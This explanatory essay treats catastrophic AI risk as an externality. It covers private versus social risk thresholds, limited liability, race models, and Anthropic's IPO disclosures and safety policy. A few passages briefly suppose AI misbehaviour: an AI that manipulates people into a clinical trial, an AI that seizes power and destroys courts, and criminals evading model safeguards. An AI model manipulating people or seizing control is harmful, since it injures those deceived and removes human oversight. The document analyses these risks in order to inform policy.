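# Catastrophic AI risk as a cost that developers do not fully bear

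## What an externality is and how the idea applies to AI

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people and does not factor into the decision to act. Pollution is the usual example. Some economists and lawyers now apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that a developer that releases a dangerous system puts other people's lives and property at risk, and takes more risk than it would if it had to pay for the consequences.

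A factory that discharges waste into a river might spend $1 million a year on wages, materials and machinery, while its waste kills fish worth $100,000 a year to the people who fish downstream. The private cost is the $1 million that the factory's owner pays. The social cost is $1.1 million, because it also includes the dead fish. If a filter would stop the damage for $40,000 a year, installing it would make the owner and the fishermen $60,000 a year better off in total. But the owner has no financial reason to buy it, because the owner would pay for all of it and the fishermen would get all of the benefit. Internalising a cost means making the person who causes it bear it, so that it affects their decision. An owner who had to pay for the dead fish would buy the filter, because it costs less than the fish.

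### Taxes and bargains

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One person, while providing a paid service to a second, incidentally helps or harms third parties, and nobody can make those who benefit pay or obtain compensation for those who suffer. His examples include factory smoke that dirties laundry and damages buildings, and rabbits that overrun the land next to a game preserve. Pigou argued that a better contract between buyer and seller cannot fix this, because the injured people are not parties to it, but that the state can, by taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidising activities that help them. Economists now call a tax equal to the cost an activity imposes on others a Pigouvian tax. A charge of $100,000 a year on the factory's discharge into the river would be one, and the factory would install the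 $40,000 filter to avoid it.

Forty years later Ronald Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that preventing such harm also causes harm. Stopping the factory hurts its owner, so the question is whether the fish are worth more than what the pollution makes it possible to produce. He then showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the better outcome whoever held the legal right. If the fishermen have a right to clean water, the factory fits the filter, because $40,000 is less than the compensation it would owe. If the factory has a right to pollute, it accepts an offer from the fishermen of between $40,000 and $100,000 to fit the filter. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it. Economists later named this result the Coase theorem, though according to Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Coase never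 meant to offer a theorem and used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to criticise the Pigouvian tradition.

Partway through his article, Coase dropped the assumption that bargaining costs nothing. To strike a bargain, people must find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. These steps often cost more than the bargain is worth. Where smoke affects a vast number of people, he thought government regulation might well do better than private deals, but he warned that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing often costs least.

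A bargain over catastrophic AI risk would run into trouble at every one of those steps. Some eight billion people are at risk. Each of them faces a probability of harm that nobody has measured, and each could reasonably think that their own contribution to a payment for caution would make no difference and leave the paying to others. Checking compliance would require knowing which AI systems are dangerous, and even specialists disagree about that. Many of the people with most to lose are not yet born. Nobody can find them, inform them or obtain their consent, so they cannot take part in a bargain. Living people may choose to speak on their behalf, but they would be acting through charity or politics rather than the self-interest that Coase's mechanism relies on.

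*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, reaches the same conclusion through a series of increasingly difficult cases. The neighbours of a noisy bakery can settle with the baker, perhaps for free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, private deals become impractical, but the city government can still act. Global pollution requires governments to cooperate, which they do badly. Politicians have little reason to care about damage that arrives years after the profits, and even less if experts disagree about whether it will happen. The essay puts the risk of extinction from AI at the far end of this series. One reader commented that any bargain requires a government able to enforce it, and that an AI system that seized power could remove that government and all the property rights it protected. This differs from the river example, because a polluting factory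 doesn't destroy the courts.

### The argument in four steps

The case for treating catastrophic AI risk as an externality comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier developers gain from deploying powerful AI systems.
2. If such a system caused a catastrophe, the damage would far exceed anything the developer can lose.
3. Developers weigh mainly their own gains and losses when they decide whether to deploy.
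4. Therefore developers accept a higher probability of catastrophe than society as a whole would accept.

Deployment is worthwhile for the developer up to a higher probability of catastrophe (the private threshold) than it is for society as a whole (the social threshold).

The first premise is that developers have a financial interest in deploying their models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached a market value of about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and its seven co-founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Most of that value reflects expected future profits, which are uncertain. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $99 the same day, and some investors doubt that the returns will ever justify the spending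 on computing. But the company can earn those profits only if it keeps deploying its models, which is enough to support the premise.

The second premise combines a settled fact of law with a conditional claim about harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a company can pay out only what it owns plus whatever its insurers cover. A catastrophe could cost far more than that. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That is eight times Anthropic's $2 trillion value on its first day of trading. Anthropic might be unable to pay even for his smaller example, Hurricane Katrina, at $125 billion, because victims cannot draw on a company's market value. Its shares would be unlikely to hold their price after its system had caused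 a disaster, and the offering was to raise only about $79.4 billion in cash, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

People dispute whether such a catastrophe is at all likely. If the probability is negligible, developers impose no cost worth worrying about, however large the imagined damage. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and he reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts it between 10 and 25 percent. These figures are opinions, since nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The survey's respondents also disagreed widely, with a tenth of them answering 25 percent or more. The argument needs a probability that is more than trivial, but it does not depend on any one of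 these figures.

The third premise is the most contested. An externality is a cost that the decision-maker leaves out of the decision, so a developer that gave strangers' losses the same weight as its own would create no externality, whatever the law allowed. Anthropic claims to be something like that developer. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that this legal form obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Hindustan Times reported that when the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Unlike polluters, developers can also point out that they too would die in the worst case.

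Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's promise to come if public benefit ever becomes costly. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. This shows that nobody outside these companies can yet verify how much weight they give the public's interests, though it doesn't prove that they ignore them.

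The premise can also hold if developers are not selfish. A developer that slows down for safety may lose its place to one that does not. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that competition could keep everyone involved working even if they all believed that they were pushing humanity towards extinction and would give up considerable wealth to reduce the risk. This version is easier to accept because it makes no claim about anyone's character, but it assumes that caution by one developer achieves little, which is less plausible for a market leader than for the tenth company in the field. Another commenter on the essay raised this objection, asking why a chief executive who valued survival and expected disaster would keep directing the company's resources towards more capable systems.

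The conclusion also depends on something the premises leave out, the benefits of AI that developers do not capture. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example of a service that benefits people who do not pay for it. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and an AI system that sped up medical progress would produce them on a large scale. Counting only the harm to outsiders would therefore overstate the gap between the private and social thresholds. The conclusion holds where the harm that developers do not bear, weighted by its probability, is larger than the benefit they do not capture.

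### Three sizes of harm

How far the argument applies depends on how severe the harm is, because the law becomes less able to make the developer pay as the harm grows, and at some point it cannot do so at all.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Damages can make the company bear the cost of an ordinary accident like this, because the victims are alive, the company is solvent and a court can put a figure on the injury. But on Weil's reading of American law in 2024, the only route clearly open to victims was negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a criminal got round a model's safeguards and used it for a massive internet scam, a developer that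 had run all the standard safety tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Victims therefore bear some of the cost of ordinary accidents, but legislators or judges could change the rule, and developers would have the money to pay.

Catastrophic harm leaves survivors but causes mass deaths or many billions of dollars in damage. Harm this large can exceed what a developer is able to pay. In Weil's example, an AI system kills a million people, and the damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to limit further harm. If it can pay at most $500 billion, a $600 billion disaster and a $6 trillion disaster cost its shareholders the same. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the damages a court could award exceed its assets and insurance.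 As Friedman points out, the victims absorb the shortfall. Whether a developer can pay depends on its wealth as well as the size of the disaster, since a company worth $2 trillion can cover losses that would bankrupt a start-up many times over.

After human extinction, no victim would remain to sue, no court to hear the case and no company to pay. The size of the developer's assets, which matters so much in a catastrophe that people survive, would therefore make no difference. Weil adds that the law could fail well before extinction, if a disaster disrupted society so badly that its courts no longer worked. Without the threat of a lawsuit, a developer might still be restrained by concern for its own people's survival or for everyone else's.

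Economic reasoning about extinction predates current AI. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents and other events that might kill everyone. As a regulator would for a dam or a drug, this method multiplies the loss by its probability and compares the result with the cost of prevention. For extinction, no market or court provides either the probability or the value of the loss, so the analyst has to estimate both.

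## How much risk a developer accepts and how much society would

Suppose a developer has finished training a system and must decide whether to deploy it. If all goes well, the developer gains G. If the system causes a catastrophe, the developer loses K, which cannot be more than everything it has. With p as the probability of catastrophe, the developer gains G with probability 1 − p and loses K with probability p. On average, deployment pays the developer if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × K, which rearranges to

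p < G / (G + K)

The fraction on the right is the private threshold. Society's calculation has the same form. If B is the benefit to everyone, including the developer, and L is the loss to everyone, deployment pays society if

p < B / (B + L)

and the fraction on the right is now the social threshold.

In a hypothetical case, the developer stands to gain $0.2 trillion or lose $1 trillion, and society stands to gain $5 trillion or lose $100 trillion. The private threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent, and the social threshold is 5/105, or 4.8 percent. Below 4.8 percent both gain on average, and above 16.7 percent both lose. Between the two thresholds, the developer gains on average while society loses.

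| Probability of catastrophe | Developer's average result | Society's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | gains $164 billion | gains $1.85 trillion |
| 10 percent | gains $80 billion | loses $5.5 trillion |
| 20 percent | loses $40 billion | loses $16 trillion |

Each party's risk threshold depends only on the ratio of its potential loss to its potential gain. The developer here could lose 5 times what it could gain and society 20 times, so the developer's threshold is higher. Its ratio is lower because it would bear 1 percent of the loss but capture 4 percent of the benefit. If the catastrophe cost $1,000 trillion instead of $100 trillion, society's threshold would fall to 0.5 percent, but the developer's would stay at 16.7 percent because its loss, K, would not change.

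The thresholds describe a yes-or-no decision, but a developer also decides how much to spend on reducing p. Cutting p by one percentage point is worth $12 billion to the developer (1 percent of G + K) and $1.05 trillion to society (1 percent of B + L). A developer whose system carried a 3 percent risk, below both thresholds, would therefore turn down a $50 billion safety programme that cut the risk to 2 percent, even though the programme's benefit to society would be about 21 times its cost.

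The formulas leave out a lot. They treat a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a sure loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. They require a dollar value for L, which is hard to set if L includes everyone's death. They also assume that nothing happens if the developer doesn't deploy, although a rival might well deploy something similar.

### What competition adds

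Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, analyse a race that drops this last assumption. Two companies compete for a large prize, which goes to the first to build a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work moves s times as fast, but runs a risk of a disaster that would cost it the prize. Suppose that safety work costs little next to the prize and that no regulator can detect unsafe companies. The two companies' combined payoff is then higher if both are careful whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But companies that copy whichever strategy earns more settle on being careful only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). (The inequalities printed in the paper point the other way, apparently by mistake, since the payoffs it describes lead to these.)

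Bova and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. If skipping safety makes a company one and a half times as fast, the zone runs from a 33 percent to a 78 percent risk of disaster. These levels are very high because a company in the model loses only the prize in a disaster, and outsiders lose nothing. The "society" that would prefer caution consists only of the two companies. So competition can push companies past the level of risk that suits them collectively, even when harm to the rest of the world is not counted.

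### A model with losses to outsiders

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) does count harm to outsiders, but it models a much milder risk, cyber breaches at an organisation that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive, up to a point, but gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. Choi also assumes that breaches do more damage when the AI is more capable, because firms give more capable systems access to more of their data and operations before learning to contain them.

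In the model, p is the probability of a breach and L is the firm's own loss from it (not society's loss, as above). The firm maximises π, its profit after subtracting the expected loss p·L. Choi then supposes that a breach also causes customers, business partners and others a total loss of e·L. A planner who cares about everyone maximises π − e·p·L, which is what the firm would maximise if its own loss from a breach were (1 + e)·L. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm would, and usually deploys less.

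Choi illustrates this with an index of deployment on which a firm would choose 4 if breaches were impossible. For financial services, he assumes that outsiders lose as much as the firm does (e = 1), and the firm chooses 1.84. His formula gives about 0.53 for a planner who controls both deployment and security spending. A regulator who can limit deployment but cannot make the firm spend more on security would choose 0.26, because limiting deployment is then the only way to reduce the damage. For healthcare, with e = 1.5, the firm chooses 1.00 and the regulator would allow no deployment.

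Choi presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. He scaled the breach costs from industry averages of between $3.48 million and $9.77 million, and no data set records how much authority firms give their AI systems. Because he included losses to outsiders but no benefits to them, the planner could only want less deployment than the firm. The firm can always pay its own losses, so the model doesn't cover bankruptcy or extinction. The model does show that even a solvent firm, fully aware of its own risks, deploys too much if part of the damage falls on others.

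### What company leaders have said

Nobody knows the real values of G, K, B and L for a frontier developer, but we can look at how much risk people say they would tolerate, or appear to tolerate. Amodei has publicly put the probability of disaster at 10 to 25 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the industry's slang for that probability, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have given similar figures in interviews, yet all three continue to build AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

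Outside forecasts tend to be lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at about one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. These figures cover different periods, and "doom" can mean human extinction or something less final, such as a permanent loss of human control.

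An executive who names 20 percent and carries on building may have accepted a much smaller risk from their own company's work. Such a figure usually describes the risk from the whole industry over many years, including systems that nobody has designed yet, while the p in the formula is the risk from one deployment by one company. The executive might believe that the total risk is 20 percent whether or not their company takes part, and that taking part changes it very little or even lowers it. That belief is convenient for them and may be wrong. They might also expect to stop later if the danger becomes clearer. In September 2026, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk all agreed it was time to pace AI development, which suggests they were not content with the risk as it stood.

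An executive's estimate of the risk can also be lower than the risk they would accept. One who puts the probability of disaster at 1 percent may be willing to accept 10 percent, but never has to decide because they believe the risk is well below that. Better evidence of the risk a company accepts would be a system it refused to release even though refusing hurt the company, or a written rule about when it will stop.

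### What developers have committed themselves to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

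Under the old pledge, whether Anthropic would pause depended on its own safeguards. It now also depends on its competitors. The same model with the same safeguards could lead to a pause when Anthropic is far ahead but not when it isn't. The case for the change is that if one company stops in a close race, the others carry on, and the world may end up no safer, or even less safe if the others are more careless. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the commitment lapses when it would be most useful. If two companies were level and both followed this rule, neither would ever have to pause.

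Other developers' policies can be even vaguer about how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework implied a tolerance by listing dangerous capabilities, such as giving a non-specialist enough expert instruction to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it gave no maximum probability for any such outcome. The assessment recommended that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a number of deaths or amount of economic damage. Without such a number, nobody can compare the developer's risk tolerance with society's.

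### What the public would accept

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth, but researchers can also ask people what they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In terms of the formula, a person who refuses that offer is treating the loss as more than 99 times as large as the benefit. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

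Answers to hypothetical questions call for some caution. Respondents give up nothing by accepting a ten-year delay in a survey, but a real delay would badly hurt a patient who needs a drug that AI might have found. People also find small probabilities hard to tell apart, and many who refused a 1 percent risk might have refused 0.1 percent just as readily. The survey's headline comparison with aviation is weaker still. Noetel compares the chance of dying on a commercial flight, 1 in 30 million, with experts' estimates of a 2 to 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. But the first is a risk per flight and the second is a risk over most of a century, and Noetel does not explain the calculation behind the figure of 4,000. The trade-off questions are more informative because they set a definite risk against a definite benefit.

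American polls from September 2026 mostly measure how worried people are and whether they want AI to slow down. The Straits Times reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. Answers vary with the wording of the question. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that 64 percent favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. In a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, 48 percent chose a pause to reduce the risks.

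The Politico poll also shows that members of the public, like executives, can believe in a risk without wanting to stop. The Blaze reported that 17 percent of the poll's 2,064 respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of it and 26 percent saw a moderate risk. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Even if every supporter of a pause was among them, about 15 percent of respondents saw such a risk and did not choose a pause.

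### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in some hazardous industries have set numerical limits on risk. British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the US standard for aircraft, which is that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour.

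The British limits apply to the risk that one person faces in one year. A forecast of human extinction can be put in the same terms because extinction would kill each of us. The Metaculus forecasters estimated that AI adds 3 percentage points to the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026, that is a risk of about 4 in 10,000 a year for each person, four times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent in a decade is about 1 in 100 a year, or a hundred times that level.

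The comparison with nuclear power is rough. A country that rejects a dangerous nuclear plant gives up fairly little, because it can get electricity from other sources. The benefits of advanced AI might be much larger and harder to get another way, which would justify a looser limit. But a limit on each individual's risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. Most people would think it far worse to lose everyone at once than to lose the same number of people in separate accidents over many generations, which would justify a stricter limit for AI.

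A risk limit is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from how often valves, pumps and other parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable record for the disasters that worry people most. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, and that this has allowed technologists to use the terms of safety engineering for thresholds that no one can verify. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. His example suggests that people can ask how much risk is acceptable even during intense competition.

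People disagree less about who should set the limit than about what it should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in 2024 and also held a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that several groups should have a say in setting the thresholds. Under a policy like Anthropic's, however, the company that profits from deployment writes the rule and can change it.

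## How limited liability rewards risk-taking

The private threshold depends on K, the most a developer can lose, and limited liability caps K. This distorts decisions in two ways. A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for spends too little on preventing it. A heavily indebted company can also profit, on average, from a gamble that is worth less overall than a safe alternative. Economists study the two problems separately because a company with no debts can still underspend on safety, and a company can gamble with lenders' money even where no outsider gets hurt.

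### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the first problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident has probability p and does harm H, and the company responsible has assets A, the damages it can expect to pay are

p × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. A company that can pay for all the harm faces its full cost. Once H is larger than A, the company acts as if the harm were only A.

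Suppose a disaster would cost $16 trillion, which is what David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States. Their estimate adds lost output, which is a little under half of the total, to a dollar value for deaths and illness. If a $5 billion safety measure cut the chance of such a disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would save society $16 billion on average, far more than its price. A company with $1 trillion at stake would save only $1 billion on average, so it wouldn't buy the measure. To break even, a company would need at least $5 trillion at stake, which is about the value of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company according to Mint.

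Under limited liability, a company has even less incentive to reduce the damage from a disaster than to prevent one. Suppose a shutdown system would halve the cost of the disaster to $8 trillion without making it any less likely. At a 1 percent risk, this would save society $80 billion on average. The company would save nothing, because it would lose all its assets in either case.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts counted the $5 billion measure as reasonable care, a company that skipped it would face a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, or $10 billion on average. The company would buy the measure, because doing so would remove all of that liability. But this works only if courts can determine which precautions a developer should have taken.

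Limited liability also encourages safety spending slightly, as T. Randolph Beard pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). If a disaster bankrupts a company, its owners would have lost the money they spent on safety anyway. At a 1 percent risk of such a disaster, a dollar of safety spending therefore costs them 99 cents on average. The $5 billion measure would still cost the owners $4.95 billion for a benefit of about $1 billion.

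### How owners can profit from a bad gamble

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the second problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). For example, a company that owes its lenders 80 might have to choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project yields 100, so the lenders get their 80 and the owners keep 20. The risky project yields either 150 or nothing, with equal probability. It is worth only 75 on average, but the owners prefer it because they keep 70 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. Their average return is therefore 35, compared with 20 from the safe project.

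Now suppose that failure also does 1,000 of harm to people outside the company. The company has nothing left to pay them with, so the owners still expect 35.

| Average result | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 20 | 35 |
| Lenders | 80 | 40 |
| Outsiders | 0 | −500 |
| Everyone | 100 | −425 |

Economists call the owners' payoff convex because it rises with success but stops falling beyond a certain loss. In *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974), Robert Merton showed how to price such a payoff by treating shares as an option to buy the company's assets for the amount of its debts. Owners use the option if the assets are worth more than the debts, and otherwise walk away. Wider swings in the assets' value make the option more valuable, because the owners get the gains while the lenders absorb the worst of the losses.

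Lenders know this and protect themselves. If they expect the company to choose the risky project, they will pay only about 40 for its promise to repay 80. They may also write limits on risk into the loan. The owners then have a reason to commit to the safe project, because doing so lets them borrow more cheaply. The outsiders in the example have no contract with the company and can't charge it more for taking risks, so their losses give the owners no such reason.

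### Investors, employees and computing contracts

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. If 19 fail and one returns $400 million, the fund has doubled its money. The fund loses the same $10 million on a failed company even if that company injured thousands of people. It therefore wants each company to aim for a rare, enormous success. The fund's managers typically keep about a fifth of the profits and repay none of the losses, so they also have a personal incentive to take risks.

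The largest AI developers now have some investors who could lose more than their stake in the developer if it caused a disaster. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the initial public offering price. A worldwide disaster would also badly damage both companies' other businesses. A pension fund that owns shares in every listed company is in a similar position. These investors have some reason to want caution, although they would count only the damage to their own holdings.

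Employees often hold stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. If a cautious plan would bring the share price to $110, an option to buy a share for $100 would be worth $10. If a riskier plan would bring the price to either $180 or $20, with equal chance, the average share price would be lower, at $100, but the option would be worth $40 on average, because the holder gains $80 if the plan works and can leave the option unused if it doesn't. Anthropic has 1.77 billion options outstanding, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Options with a fixed price far below the market price behave almost like ordinary shares, so risk is less attractive to people who joined early.

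The timing of share sales also matters, because anyone who sells before a disaster keeps the money. Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading. The Tech Portal reports that the co-founders and anyone holding more than 0.5 percent must wait up to a year to sell at least some of their shares. A longer wait gives them a greater stake in what happens after a release, but a dangerous system could take more than a year to cause harm.

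Computing contracts can work like the debt of 80 in the example, because the payments fall due whether or not the company earns enough to cover them. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Some commitments run as far as 2045, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, and a long pause in releasing new models would put that growth at risk.

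But Anthropic is not close to bankruptcy. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share offering added about $79.4 billion, and a private sale of shares to AMD, Nvidia and other companies added $26 billion, for a total of about $237 billion before any spending since then. That would cover the next year's commitments three times over. Most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic therefore has less incentive to gamble with creditors' money today than a poorer rival with similar contracts would have, though that incentive would grow if its revenue stalled.

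### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that describes its business and its risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of AI systems taking harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Anthropic also said that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety measures, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

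These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning also gives a company some protection if disappointed investors later sue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic understated the danger. He complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads Anthropic as claiming that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors both that this research could outpace its safety measures and that the business depends on it.

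In the Fortune article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the prospectus covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. Job losses and rogue AI systems appear in it as possible expenses for the company. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to other people. His own examples are ordinary harms, such as a doctor who relied too much on an algorithm and became less skilled.

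A prospectus exists to inform investors, so leaving out costs to the public does not show that Anthropic's managers ignore those costs. Chakravorti still identifies the gap between the harm to the public and the loss to investors, which makes the harm an externality. Investors have a financial reason to care about a disaster only as far as it lowers the value of their shares, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A Public Risk Statement would tell people more about the rest of the harm, but it would not make Anthropic pay for it.

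OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers in June and may list its shares in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. It had ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Because the filing is confidential, investors cannot yet compare OpenAI's account of the same risks with Anthropic's.

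### Why victims cannot collect a company's market value

Before Anthropic's IPO, reports put its expected value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and others may still receive. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares fell from a first-day high of $114.99 to around $95 by mid-afternoon. That drop reduced the company's value by roughly $350 billion in a few hours, even though no disaster had occurred.

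Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors would pay for a claim on future profits. When they buy existing shares, their money goes to the seller, not the company. A court can take only what the company owns, such as cash, equipment and the rights to its models. Anthropic leases much of its computing equipment, so a court could not take that equipment to compensate victims. Few buyers would pay much for a model that had just caused a catastrophe. The company could try to raise money by issuing new shares, but investors would be very unlikely to buy them if the money were going straight to victims.

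Anthropic's cash after the share sale, about $237 billion, would cover 1.5 percent of the harm from a $16 trillion disaster if victims received all of it. But in an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets generally collect from those assets first. Most injured people would share what remained with the company's other creditors, including suppliers whose contracts it had broken.

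### Whether large companies have enough to lose

Shareholders still have a reason to be careful, because they lose the company's market value in a disaster even though victims don't receive it. A developer worth $1 trillion has far more to lose than a start-up with a few months' cash. If the company in the debt example had another 200 of assets, its owners would expect 220 from the safe project but only 195 from the risky one. They would choose the safe project, because the company would have to use those assets to repay its lenders if the risky one failed.

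Wealth does less to correct underspending on safety. The company in the $16 trillion example has $1 trillion at stake and no debts, yet it still turns down a safety measure whose benefit to society is three times its cost. A company that causes harm may also lose customers, but customers react most strongly to products that hurt them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure does much less to prevent catastrophes that injure people who never bought the product. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in a larger role for insurance, but the point does not depend on insurance, because bystanders have no purchases to withhold.

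### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose and the interests of outsiders alongside shareholders' returns. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. They could likewise refuse to release a profitable but dangerous AI system. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic told investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

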